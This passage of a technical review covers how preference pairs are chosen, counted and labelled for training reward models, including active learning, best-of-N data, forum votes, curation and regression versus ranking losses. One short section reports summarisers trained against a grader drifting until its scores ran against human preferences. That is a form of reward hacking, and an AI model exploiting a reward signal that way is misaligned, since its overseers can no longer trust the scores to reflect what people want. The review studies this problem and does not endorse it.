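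In each round, the researchers sampled 20,000 candidate pairs of answers from 500 prompts with ten answers each. A gold model labelled between 125 and 1,000 of these pairs, and the researchers retrained a small three-layer grader on all the labels so far. They tested how well the grader ordered 500 new answers to each test prompt and how highly the gold model rated its top choice. They compared two versions of D-optimality with six other rules for choosing pairs. One of the six picked the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, another picked those with the largest predicted gaps, and a third picked pairs with varied features and ignored the predictions.

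The two D-optimal versions did best across three language models and two sets of prompts, and their results varied less between random seeds. They also did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. The researchers present these gains as learning curves and don't say how many labels were saved overall. The grader worked from fixed embeddings, so selection and retraining took little compute. A pair's rating could go out of date much faster in a large grader whose whole network changes during training.

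### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues tested whether the two answers in a pair need to respond to the same prompt. They generated two answers to each prompt and formed 40,000 pairs, either within prompts or by drawing two answers at random from the whole dataset. The simulated raters from their comparison of losses then labeled the pairs. Graders trained on the cross-prompt pairs were better at picking the best of 500 answers to a single prompt, for both datasets, all six language models and all three types of grader.

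To find out why, the researchers had the gold model score ten answers to each prompt and kept only two. In the "similar" condition they kept the two middle-ranked answers, and in the "diversified" condition they kept the best and the worst. With similar answers, same-prompt comparisons often produced a grader that didn't help select answers, while cross-prompt comparisons worked much better. The advantage of cross-prompt comparisons shrank with diversified answers. Across all conditions, cross-prompt comparisons helped most where same-prompt answers were closest in score.

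Sun and colleagues also report that randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had gaps about as narrow as those in the similar condition, and conclude that ordinary datasets probably have the same problem. This is surprising because, if the scores of the ten answers followed a bell curve, random pairs would differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.25 for the middle two answers and 3.08 for the best and worst.

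The result for similar answers is also awkward to explain, because each answer in those cross-prompt pairs is average for its own prompt, so the gap between them comes mostly from the prompts. If the gold model learned from same-prompt comparisons, as most reward models do, its scores for different prompts include offsets that no rater has confirmed. But the labels still helped the grader choose between answers to the same prompt, so they must also have contained useful information about quality.

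Shen and colleagues found that cross-prompt pairs helped with every selection rule, and most with the rule that picks pairs whose predictions are closest to 50%. Based on the Fisher formula, this may be because tied answers to the same prompt often have similar features, whereas tied answers to different prompts can have very different ones.

Neither paper tested cross-prompt comparisons with human raters. A gold model can always score both a recipe and a piece of code, but a person would have to decide what it means for one to be better than the other. Shen and colleagues accept that the method requires a single scale for both prompts. Using a single scale is easiest to defend when the prompts differ by only a word or two.

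### Close pairs or clear winners

Labeling close pairs is best supported when the aim is to rank a fixed set of items. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated raters comparing 100 items with known values. They adapted the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar running scores. Their best version chose pairs with a high $p(1-p)$ and used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. Each item had its own score, so every pair's feature difference was the same size and $p(1-p)$ was a natural guide. The experiment did not test whether this method helps a grader learn which features matter, which it must do to score new answers.

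Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also favour close pairs, but only if their order is still uncertain. Their rule subtracts the estimated gap from its margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result. For example, a pair with a gap of 2 and a margin of 1.5 needs no more labels because the order is clear, but a pair with a gap of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 needs more. In an idealised problem with $d$ independent weights, one of which has a small value $\epsilon$, a rule that only reduces the margins of error needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels against 200 when $d$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

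The rule was tested on Anthropic's human comparisons by training only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. It gave higher held-out accuracy than five alternatives. D-optimality did well early and then levelled off, while picking the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps lagged at first and caught up later. When the graders chose the best of eight new answers, two larger reward models also gave higher scores to the choices of the grader trained with the rule, though its lead over D-optimality was small and some margins of error included zero. The theory relies on labelling the same near-tied pair repeatedly, but each pair in the Anthropic data has only one label.

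Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, make the opposite recommendation. They collected answers from 30 language models and had another language model score each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In each pair, the answer with the higher average was labelled the better one. They trained graders on these pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They also trained language models on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate grader.

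| How the pair was chosen | Grader's gain on RewardBench 2 | DPO model's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two likely best answers (DTS) | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Small model against large model (DeltaQwen) | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Pairs with large predicted gaps in quality did well on both tests. Selecting for the best answers did worse than random selection because it produced pairs of strong answers of similar quality. Melikidze and colleagues found that 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs could train a better DPO model than 60,000 random ones. Graders improved more gradually, and even random pairs worked well for training them. The researchers attribute this to variety, which seems to matter more than large gaps when training graders.

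Another way to widen the gaps is to generate $N$ answers, have raters pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes such pairs, assuming that the rejected answer is an independent draw and the labels have no errors. A grader trained on them gives an answer a score of approximately $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant, where $F$ is the share of the pool that the answer beats. The score gap between answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles is therefore 0.59 when $N$ is 2 and 8.8 when $N$ is 16. The order of the answers stays correct, but the gaps depend on $N$ and no longer show how consistently raters prefer one answer to another, which matters for reinforcement learning.

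A large $N$ also means that most ordinary answers appear in the comparisons only as losers, if at all. The chosen answer falls below the median 25% of the time when $N$ is 2, but only 0.4% of the time when $N$ is 8. In simulations, a large $N$ gave higher accuracy with few labels, while $N=2$ matched or beat it from about 8,000 labels onwards. When an existing reward model labelled answers from a Llama model, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, and, unlike in the simulations, $N=2$ never became more accurate.

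Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when human labels are scarce. They suggest that a knockout tournament can find the best of $N$ answers in about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so making 2,048 pairs this way would take about 30,700 human choices. A large $N$ saves labeling effort only if a rater can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which is more plausible for images than for long answers.

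Accuracy also depends on the pool of candidate answers, even when raters share one standard. On a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues found that adding low-scoring answers to the pool raised accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it.

Developers can also discard close pairs after labelling. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an initial grader on Anthropic's human labels and kept the pairs with the widest score gaps. They trained a second grader on those pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared the resulting model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

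| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, widest gaps | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 70% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 75% | 50% |

These are the best results from several cut-offs, so they somewhat overstate performance. The second grader's held-out accuracy barely changed. Its average predicted probability for the human choice rose, which Lin and colleagues count as an improvement, but wider score gaps on the pairs it already ordered correctly would have the same effect. They also had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, and less than half the time on the fifth with the narrowest. The pairs with narrow gaps may have poor labels, or people may legitimately disagree about them.

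Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs before collecting any labels, and judge the choice by how well the final DPO model performs rather than how well a grader does. Their rule weights each direction in feature space by how much an error there would harm the final model. In a simulation, the final model's average shortfall from the best possible one was 4–44% smaller than with Dope, an earlier design for ranking answers. Sampling pairs in proportion to how often the starting model writes each answer did poorly. A model trained on the half of Anthropic's existing comparisons selected by the rule had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1, than one trained on an arbitrary half.

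| Study | Source of labels | What it tested | Pairs it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Gold model | Grader | Uncertain result, unusual feature difference |
| Sun and colleagues | Gold model with simulated errors | Grader | Different prompts, if same-prompt answers are alike |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Simulated raters | Ranking of 100 fixed items | Close pairs |
| Zhao and Jun | People | Grader | Close pairs whose order is uncertain |
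| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model | Grader and DPO model | Large predicted gaps |
| Pukdee and colleagues | Simulated scores or a reward model | Grader | Wide gaps if labels are scarce |
| Lin and colleagues | People | Grader and model trained with it | Widest 40–60% of gaps |
| Han and colleagues | Simulation, sentiment classifier or people | DPO model | Most useful to the final model |

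The number of labels probably explains part of the disagreement. Fisher information describes small corrections to weights that are already roughly right, but a new grader may have the order of two answers backwards. On average, one label favors the true order over its exact reverse by a log-likelihood ratio of $(2p-1)\Delta$, which is 0.12 at a gap of 0.5 and 2.7 at a gap of 3. Labels at the wider gap therefore correct a reversed order about 22 times as fast. Once the grader has the broad order right, closer pairs refine it. This fits the simulations by Pukdee and colleagues and the slow start of the smallest-gap rule in Zhao and Jun's experiment.

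### How selection can go wrong

DeltaQwen, in the first results table, shows the danger of training a grader only on easy contrasts. It always pairs an answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and labels the larger model's answer the winner without consulting a judge. The DPO model did very well, but the grader gained about a third as much as one trained on random pairs. The grader could succeed in training by recognising the larger model's style, which helps little when comparing two competent answers. Lin and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they kept too few pairs. Performance fell, and they suggest that the grader had learned a "relatively simplified preference".

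Rules that choose pairs by the grader's own uncertainty can miss pairs on which the grader is confident but wrong. Suppose a grader gives too much credit for length and scores a long answer 3 points above a short one, when raters would split evenly. The true value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, but the grader's estimate is 0.045, so the rule is unlikely to select the pair and expose the mistake. It may also use many labels on pairs that would divide raters no matter how many labels were collected. Zhao and Jun built an artificial example with 60 easy pairs, which differed in many ways, and 40 hard pairs, which mostly differed in the same way. The rule that picks the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps concentrated on the hard pairs and left the order of many easy ones uncertain, even after 20,000 labels.

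### Adaptive pairing in schools

Exam researchers had a related problem with adaptive comparative judgement. Whitehouse and Pollitt present this method as an alternative to marking in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*. Judges see two pieces of students' work and pick the better one. A logistic model turns their choices into scores, and software uses the running scores to choose further pairs. Alastair Pollitt and others claimed reliabilities above 0.93, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional marking. Reliability here is the share of variation in estimated scores that does not come from estimation error.

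In 2015, Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate this figure. He and Chris Wheadon of the judging platform No More Marking also discussed the subject in a conference paper, *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015).

To see how the inflation arises, suppose 100 essays are equally good and judges choose by tossing a coin. The first round produces 50 winners and 50 losers. If the second round pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, the only comparisons between the two groups are those from the first round, all of which the winners won. The model therefore gives the two groups very different scores, even though the essays are equally good. Random pairing would soon let some losers beat winners and pull the scores back together. If chance raises the variance of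 the scores from 1 to 2.5 while the estimated error variance stays at 0.5, reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 without any improvement in the ranking.

Bramley and his colleague Vitello later tested adaptive pairing with real examiners. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes how one set of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs from 150 English exam essays, while another judged random pairs. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that concerns about inflated reliability led one platform, Digital Assess, to make its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The 2024 paper nevertheless states that adaptive pairing extracts more information from each judgement. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) repeats Bramley's warning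 in a study of newer selection methods.

This inflation doesn't affect the tournament result from Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, because they compared their estimates with known true values, which developers working with human raters don't have. Zhao and Jun deal with a related problem in the version of their method that has a guarantee. Their margins of error are valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier labels, so the method ends by collecting new labels for every pair it selected and training the final grader on those alone. This roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

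Held-out accuracy can mislead in a similar way if the test pairs come from the selected sample. Suppose half of all pairs have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 3. A grader that orders every pair correctly matches 79% of labels on a random sample. If the developer discards the close pairs before setting aside a test set, the same grader scores 95%. If an active learning rule keeps only the close pairs, it scores 62%. To compare selection methods fairly, developers need a separate test set, drawn at random from the pairs the grader will be used on.

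## Graders trained on growing numbers of human comparisons

Human labels are expensive, so few researchers have varied the number of labels over a wide range. Stiennon and colleagues did so in 2020, training seven graders, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the grader's size by about 1.8.

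At those rates, doubling the grader's size improves accuracy about as much as tripling the data. Because each doubling of the data adds the same gain, accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, much like the diminishing returns that Aouad and colleagues found with simulated raters in 2026. If the trend continued, going from 64,000 comparisons to a million would add about 4.4 points. The trend has to flatten eventually, because disagreement between raters limits how often any grader can match them.

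### How well the summary graders matched people

Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs (±2), while the researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4). Given the margins of error, the two rates could be equal. Both rates come from pairs of summaries written by one small model. Elsewhere, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the best raters on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the pairs agreed about 95% of the time. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from details that one of them had missed, though people also give in to each other in discussions.

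Most pairs had only one label, and attempts to clean the data generally made the grader less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. When Lin and colleagues later discarded close pairs, the gains were in the model trained with the grader, not in the grader's own accuracy.

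The table shows how often different judges matched a rater's choice. In each row, one model wrote both summaries.

| Summaries compared | Another rater | 1.3-billion grader | 6.7-billion grader | Picking the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3-billion model | 68.6% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion model | 70.8% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion model after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 55.8% |
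| News, 6.7-billion model | 66.9% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 62.4% |

In every row, the larger grader matched a rater about as often as a second rater did, but its accuracy varied by more than eight points across rows. Based on the trend, the training data would have to double more than seven times to raise accuracy by that much. Accuracy figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the test pairs are similar.

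The grader's agreement with raters on news summaries overstates how well it transferred, given that it was trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries. Picking the longer news summary matched raters 62.4% of the time, and the grader beat that rule by only four points. On Reddit summaries from the same kind of model, it beat the rule by 13 points.

Stiennon and colleagues then looked for specific weaknesses. They asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, and checked whether the grader preferred the edited versions. The larger grader did so 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a separate group of people. It was as good as people when the edit lengthened the summary (89.2% against 88.6%), but much worse when the edit shortened it (66.0% against 76.2%). The smaller grader preferred the shortened versions 63.6% of the time, so five times as many parameters hardly reduced the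 bias. (The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for these tests.)

Both graders nearly always gave a summary a lower score when it swapped the roles of the people involved. They also had odd failures that ordinary accuracy didn't reveal. On posts that told embarrassing stories, the smaller grader usually scored a summary higher when an irrelevant "What should I do?" was added at the end. About two-thirds of the posts in the full dataset were about relationships, where people often ask for advice, so the grader may have learned to reward the question. The larger grader mostly avoided this mistake, but it scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller grader.

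The researchers also used human raters to test the effects of heavy optimisation. They used an earlier grader, trained on about three-quarters of the data, to train summarising models with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. Raters then compared the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training raters liked them less than the grader predicted. Eventually the grader's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Gao and colleagues later reproduced this pattern using a gold model in place of human raters.

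The final grader was trained on about 17,600 more comparisons than the earlier one. In nearly half of these additional comparisons, both summaries came from a single model that the researchers had already trained against the earlier grader. The earlier grader's training data included few or no summaries of this kind, so an improvement between the two versions can't be attributed to the number of comparisons alone.

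### What counts as one comparison

The number of comparisons also depends on how researchers count them, because ranking $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reports 33,000 training prompts for the grader. These would give about 200,000 pairs if raters ranked four answers to each prompt, or about 1.2 million if they ranked nine.

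In a ranking of nine answers, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. There are $9! = 362{,}880$ possible rankings, so one ranking contains at most $\log_2 9! \approx 18.5$ bits of information, whereas 36 independent pairwise choices could contain 36 bits. Errors in the pairs are also correlated, because a rater who misreads the best answer and puts it last gets all eight of its comparisons wrong.

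Each answer also appears in $K-1$ pairs. If developers shuffle all the pairs together, one pass through the data can use the same answer in eight separate updates when a prompt has nine answers, which is a little like making eight passes. A blog summary of the InstructGPT paper, also titled *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2023), says this is why shuffled pairs led to overfitting. OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch, so that each answer contributes to a single update that combines all its comparisons. This also saves computation, which is the reason Ouyang and colleagues give in the conference version of the paper. With nine answers, the grader runs nine times instead of 72.

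Averaging the losses within a prompt also gives every prompt the same total weight, so a prompt with 36 pairs counts the same as one with six. The number of prompts is therefore a better guide to the size of such a dataset than the number of pairs.

### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, instead of paying raters. They took two replies to the same question and labelled the one with more net votes as the winner, counting acceptance by the person who asked as an extra vote. This gave them about 15 million pairs, over 200 times as many as in the summary dataset. They trained graders with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in one pass through the data, using the standard pairwise loss.

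These labels differ from ordinary comparisons because each one pools the votes of many people, none of whom were asked to compare the two replies. An earlier reply also has longer to collect votes. Even so, the size of the vote gap made little difference to how useful a pair was for training. Wang and colleagues tested graders on human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. A grader trained on pairs one or two votes apart matched 63.1% of those choices, and one trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart matched 62.5%. The wider gaps gave better results on one general benchmark and worse results on another.

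The main experiment measured how the loss on different kinds of test changed as training continued.

| Kind of test | What the grader has to do | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject well-written answers that are wrong or off-topic | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in maths, code or science | No improvement | Improves on some, worsens on others | Improves on all |
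| Subjective | Predict which answer people or GPT-4 preferred | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

On the adversarial tests, the loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by a similar percentage. A single rate of improvement per doubling can mislead, however, because on the objective tests, training on forum votes helped the largest grader judge difficult science questions but made the 7-billion-parameter grader worse at them.

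### Why the subjective tests stayed flat

Wang and colleagues suspect that a conflict over style is the cause. Forum voters tended to prefer longer replies, and the graders relied too heavily on length at first. Early in training, a grader was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer reply, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose. Graders with more data and more parameters depended less on length, which would lower their scores on a test whose raters like long answers.

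To check this, the researchers adjusted for style. For each test pair they computed

$$R = \alpha D + \beta^\top Z$$

where $D$ is the grader's score gap and $Z$ holds the differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. They chose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best predicted the test labels, so each grader got credit for the test raters' taste in style. After this adjustment the 72-billion grader beat the 7-billion one, except on the labels from GPT-4. More training data still didn't help, and the researchers leave this as an open question.

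The results on HelpSteer2, one of the subjective tests, are especially hard to explain by style. Trained raters labelled this dataset under strict quality control, and adjusting for style hardly changed the results. Yet more forum data brought no improvement on this test either.

Disagreement between raters also limits how often a grader can match their choices, so it must account for some of the errors. But a 7-billion-parameter grader trained on two million forum pairs was far from that limit. It matched only 63% of the Chatbot Arena choices, while a later 8-billion-parameter grader matched 77%.

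The loss can also rise when a grader's score gaps become too large, even if it orders the answers just as well. This may explain some of the worsening curves, but it can't be the whole explanation, because fitting $\alpha$ corrects the overall scale of the gaps and the results still didn't improve with more data.

A mismatch between groups of raters fits the evidence better. StackExchange voters and chatbot users may differ in more than their preferences for length and formatting. If so, more StackExchange votes give a more precise estimate of what those voters want, but this eventually stops helping to predict what chatbot users will choose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a comparison of nearly 40 public datasets. The dataset that led to the highest accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices, 69.4%, was a set of about 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena itself.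 But the grader trained on those votes averaged only 61.7 across seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for the best dataset.

If the mismatch is the problem, forum votes could still teach a grader useful features, and fewer, more relevant labels could then correct how much weight it gives each one. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on three smaller datasets, with and without training it on forum votes first.

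| Second dataset | Comparisons | Chatbot Arena, without forum stage | Chatbot Arena, with | Maths, without | Maths, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

The forum stage helped on both tests, but least when the second dataset was largest. A cleaner experiment would take the second set of labels from the same group of people as the test labels.

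### Human labels as a guide for automatic curation

Liu and colleagues believed that existing preference data are plentiful but poorly labelled. Training on all the public datasets together gave an average score of 68.9, slightly worse than training on the best one alone. They collected 40 million public pairs, over 99% of which contain prompts or answers written by language models, and used a two-stage process to select 26 million for training.

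In the first stage, raters checked a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled many more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs included in their instructions as examples. A grader trained on the language models' labels, and the researchers tested it on the human ones to find its weak spots. For each human-checked pair, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for the next round of labelling. If $p$ is the probability the grader gave to the correct choice, the number retrieved was

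$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5\end{cases}$$

The method therefore added eight similar pairs for each pair the grader got wrong, and one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. Methods that choose pairs by the grader's own uncertainty can miss its confident mistakes, whereas this method also searches for pairs similar to those mistakes.

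After eight rounds, the second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. The best grader so far checked the existing labels, and language models judged the pairs where it disagreed with the label. The researchers also trained a separate grader on only the human-checked labels, as a further test of consistency.

People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, and perhaps far fewer. The team reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

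The best-known result comes from an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter grader trained on 1.8% of them, about 290,000 pairs, scored higher on average than the best earlier open grader, which had 70 billion parameters. The same number of ordinary comparisons might not be enough. Human-checked labels had guided the curation of the whole mixture, so even a small sample benefited from that work.

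### Quantity, curation and base model

Liu and colleagues ran several experiments that help separate these effects. The scores are averages over six or seven benchmarks, and the starting points differ, so the changes can't simply be added up.

| Change | What stayed the same | Effect on average score |
|---|---|---|
| Add 12 million uncurated pairs | Seed data | Almost none |
| Filter pairs with language models alone | First round of curation | +0.1 |
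| Add pairs checked by people with tools | First round of curation | +3.2 |
| Add discarded pairs with their labels reversed | Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million curated pairs | +2.8 |
| Use Qwen3 8B instead of Qwen3 0.6B | 26 million curated pairs | +8.4 |
| Use Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen3 8B | 26 million curated pairs | +6.5 |

More data improved the score only after curation. The score then rose steadily as the curated dataset grew, with the largest gains in the automatic second stage. Most of the added pairs had no new human label, so this is evidence about applying human judgements to more of the existing data rather than about collecting more judgements.

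Human checking improved the grader by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. This could be chance, because each labelling method used a different set of pairs and the sets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points. Giving raters a description of what a good answer to each prompt should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and letting them use search engines and language models raised it to 3.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from better-informed judgements, such as those made after checking a fact or running code. The experiment covered only one round of curation, because repeating the whole process for each method was impractical.

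The choice of base model mattered as much as many of the changes to the data. With the same 26 million pairs, the grader built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 and the one built on Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3. Llama's advantage didn't extend to smaller models, where the 3-billion-parameter Llama grader scored slightly below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen one. Data still account for a large improvement on the same base model, since an earlier Skywork grader built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 69.1.

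Many benchmark labels come from language models or automatic checks, so a curation method that relies on language models might simply learn to agree with them. This is less likely to be the main explanation for the benchmark results because, in a separate human evaluation, the Llama-based grader agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

The gain from reversed labels is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe the reversals as corrections, but an original label could also record a genuine minority preference. In a related test on forum votes, Wang and colleagues used an existing grader to find pairs on which it disagreed with the voters, then trained new graders only on those pairs. The new graders matched about 38% of Chatbot Arena choices, so reversing their verdicts would match about 62%, nearly as many as graders trained on the remaining pairs matched.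 Wang and colleagues argue that the contradictory votes reflect real preferences, and that filtering them out replaces the voters' preferences with the filtering grader's.

Their result doesn't show whether the labels were mistakes or sincere choices, because random labels would produce the same pattern. If researchers select only the pairs whose labels contradict a grader, a new grader trained on those pairs will learn the opposite preferences in either case. Liu and colleagues report 92% agreement on the pairs their method reversed, which suggests that many of the original labels were errors. They acknowledge that they did not rigorously check the discarded pairs, and that strict guidelines for raters may leave out minority preferences.

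## Ranking compared with direct prediction of scores

The graders trained on summaries and forum votes learned from comparisons, whereas a regression grader learns from ratings. If a rater gave answer $y$ the rating $h$, the loss is $(r_\theta(x,y)-h)^2$, so training moves the grader's score towards $h$. How well each approach matches raters depends on the loss and on the information missing from its labels.

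A rating depends on both the answer's quality and the rater's generosity. Suppose rater $j$ gives answer $i$ the rating $h_{ij}=q_i+b_j+e_{ij}$, where $q_i$ is quality, $b_j$ is generosity and $e_{ij}$ is noise. Subtracting two ratings by the same person cancels $b_j$, and a direct comparison of two answers doesn't include it. A regression grader has no input that identifies the rater. If raters receive answers at random, their generosity only adds noise, but if a strict rater handles all the coding answers, the grader learns that code deserves low scores. Ratings are also coarse, so two answers of different quality can both get a 3. A comparison separates those answers but gives no absolute level, since the winner may be excellent or just the better of two bad answers.

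Human ratings can also be partly comparative. Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *COMET-poly* that people who score translations usually see several in a row and calibrate each score against the other translations. Giving a regression grader one other translation of the same sentence as extra input raised its correlation with human scores from 0.105 to 0.160.

### The same answers, rated and compared

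Shah and colleagues tested scoring against pairwise comparison with human raters, but they didn't train graders on the results. A fair test of graders needs both scores and comparisons for the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues released such data in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (NVIDIA, ICLR 2025). Raters saw a prompt with two answers and rated each on five qualities, including helpfulness, using a five-point scale. They then chose the better answer and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

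All the graders started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse answer. In the table, $\Delta$ is the score gap and $m$ is the recorded strength of preference, from 1 to 3.

| Training | Loss | Score, starting from Llama | Score, starting from the regression grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | $(r-h)^2$ | 93.0 | – |
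| Standard pairwise loss | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Pairwise loss with margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled pairwise loss | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The standard pairwise loss did worse than regression. Scaling it by how strongly raters preferred one answer nearly closed the gap, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little if the loss uses everything that raters recorded. The remaining difference of 0.3 points is too small to favour either approach, because a score of 93% on 2,985 questions has a sampling error of about half a point. The training data also differed. The regression grader learned from about 20,000 rated answers, while the ranking graders had only 6,766 pairs, mainly because the researchers removed pairs on which raters disagreed.

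Scaling also changes what the score gap means. Suppose 60% of raters find answer A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The standard loss settles where $\sigma(\Delta)=0.6$, so A scores higher. The scaled loss settles where

$$\sigma(\Delta)=\frac{0.6\times 1}{0.6\times 1+0.4\times 3}=\frac{1}{3}$$

so B scores higher. The scaled loss therefore takes some account of how strongly raters feel, but its gaps no longer predict how many raters will choose each answer.

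Combining the approaches gave the best result. A grader trained first by regression and then with the scaled loss scored 93.7 on RewardBench. The second stage of training had shifted the grader's weights away from those of the regression grader. The researchers extended that shift to about one and a half times its original size, which raised the score to 94.1. This was the highest score among more than 140 graders on RewardBench's public leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

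The advantage over regression alone is modest. For every grader, the researchers reported the best RewardBench score among several saved versions, which favours lucky results. They later found that 42 training prompts shared some wording with the benchmark. Retraining without those prompts lowered the combined grader's score from 93.7 to 93.3.

### Why converted ratings added nothing

Developers can make comparisons from existing ratings by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. Wang and colleagues did this with their own data and trained the regression grader further on the converted pairs. Its score went from 93.0 to 92.9, compared with 93.7 for preferences collected directly.

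The pairs converted from ratings add no human judgements to those the regression grader was trained on. They also leave out pairs with equal ratings, although raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs rated equally helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that people have different expectations when they rate answers one at a time than when they compare them. Their raters did both in one sitting, and the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, so using separate groups of raters for the two tasks might have produced more distinct information.

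The researchers also used DPO to train a language model on each type of pair. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the starting model scored 38.1. Training on collected preferences raised the score to 40.4, while training on converted pairs lowered it to 32.6.

This does not prove that converted pairs are a poor way to train a grader from scratch. Wang and colleagues report disappointing early experiments with this approach but give no figures, and machine translation researchers have had better results.

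### The older test in machine translation

In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) at the company Unbabel trained three graders for translations, one on ranked pairs and two by regression. They built the ranked pairs from ratings out of 100 and left out pairs whose ratings were within about 25 points of each other. One regression grader predicted how much editing a translation needed, and the other predicted a score based on the errors that trained annotators had marked.

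The ranking grader turns four texts into vectors: the source sentence $s$, a human reference translation $r$, a better translation $h^+$ and a worse one $h^-$. If $d$ is the distance between two vectors, the loss is

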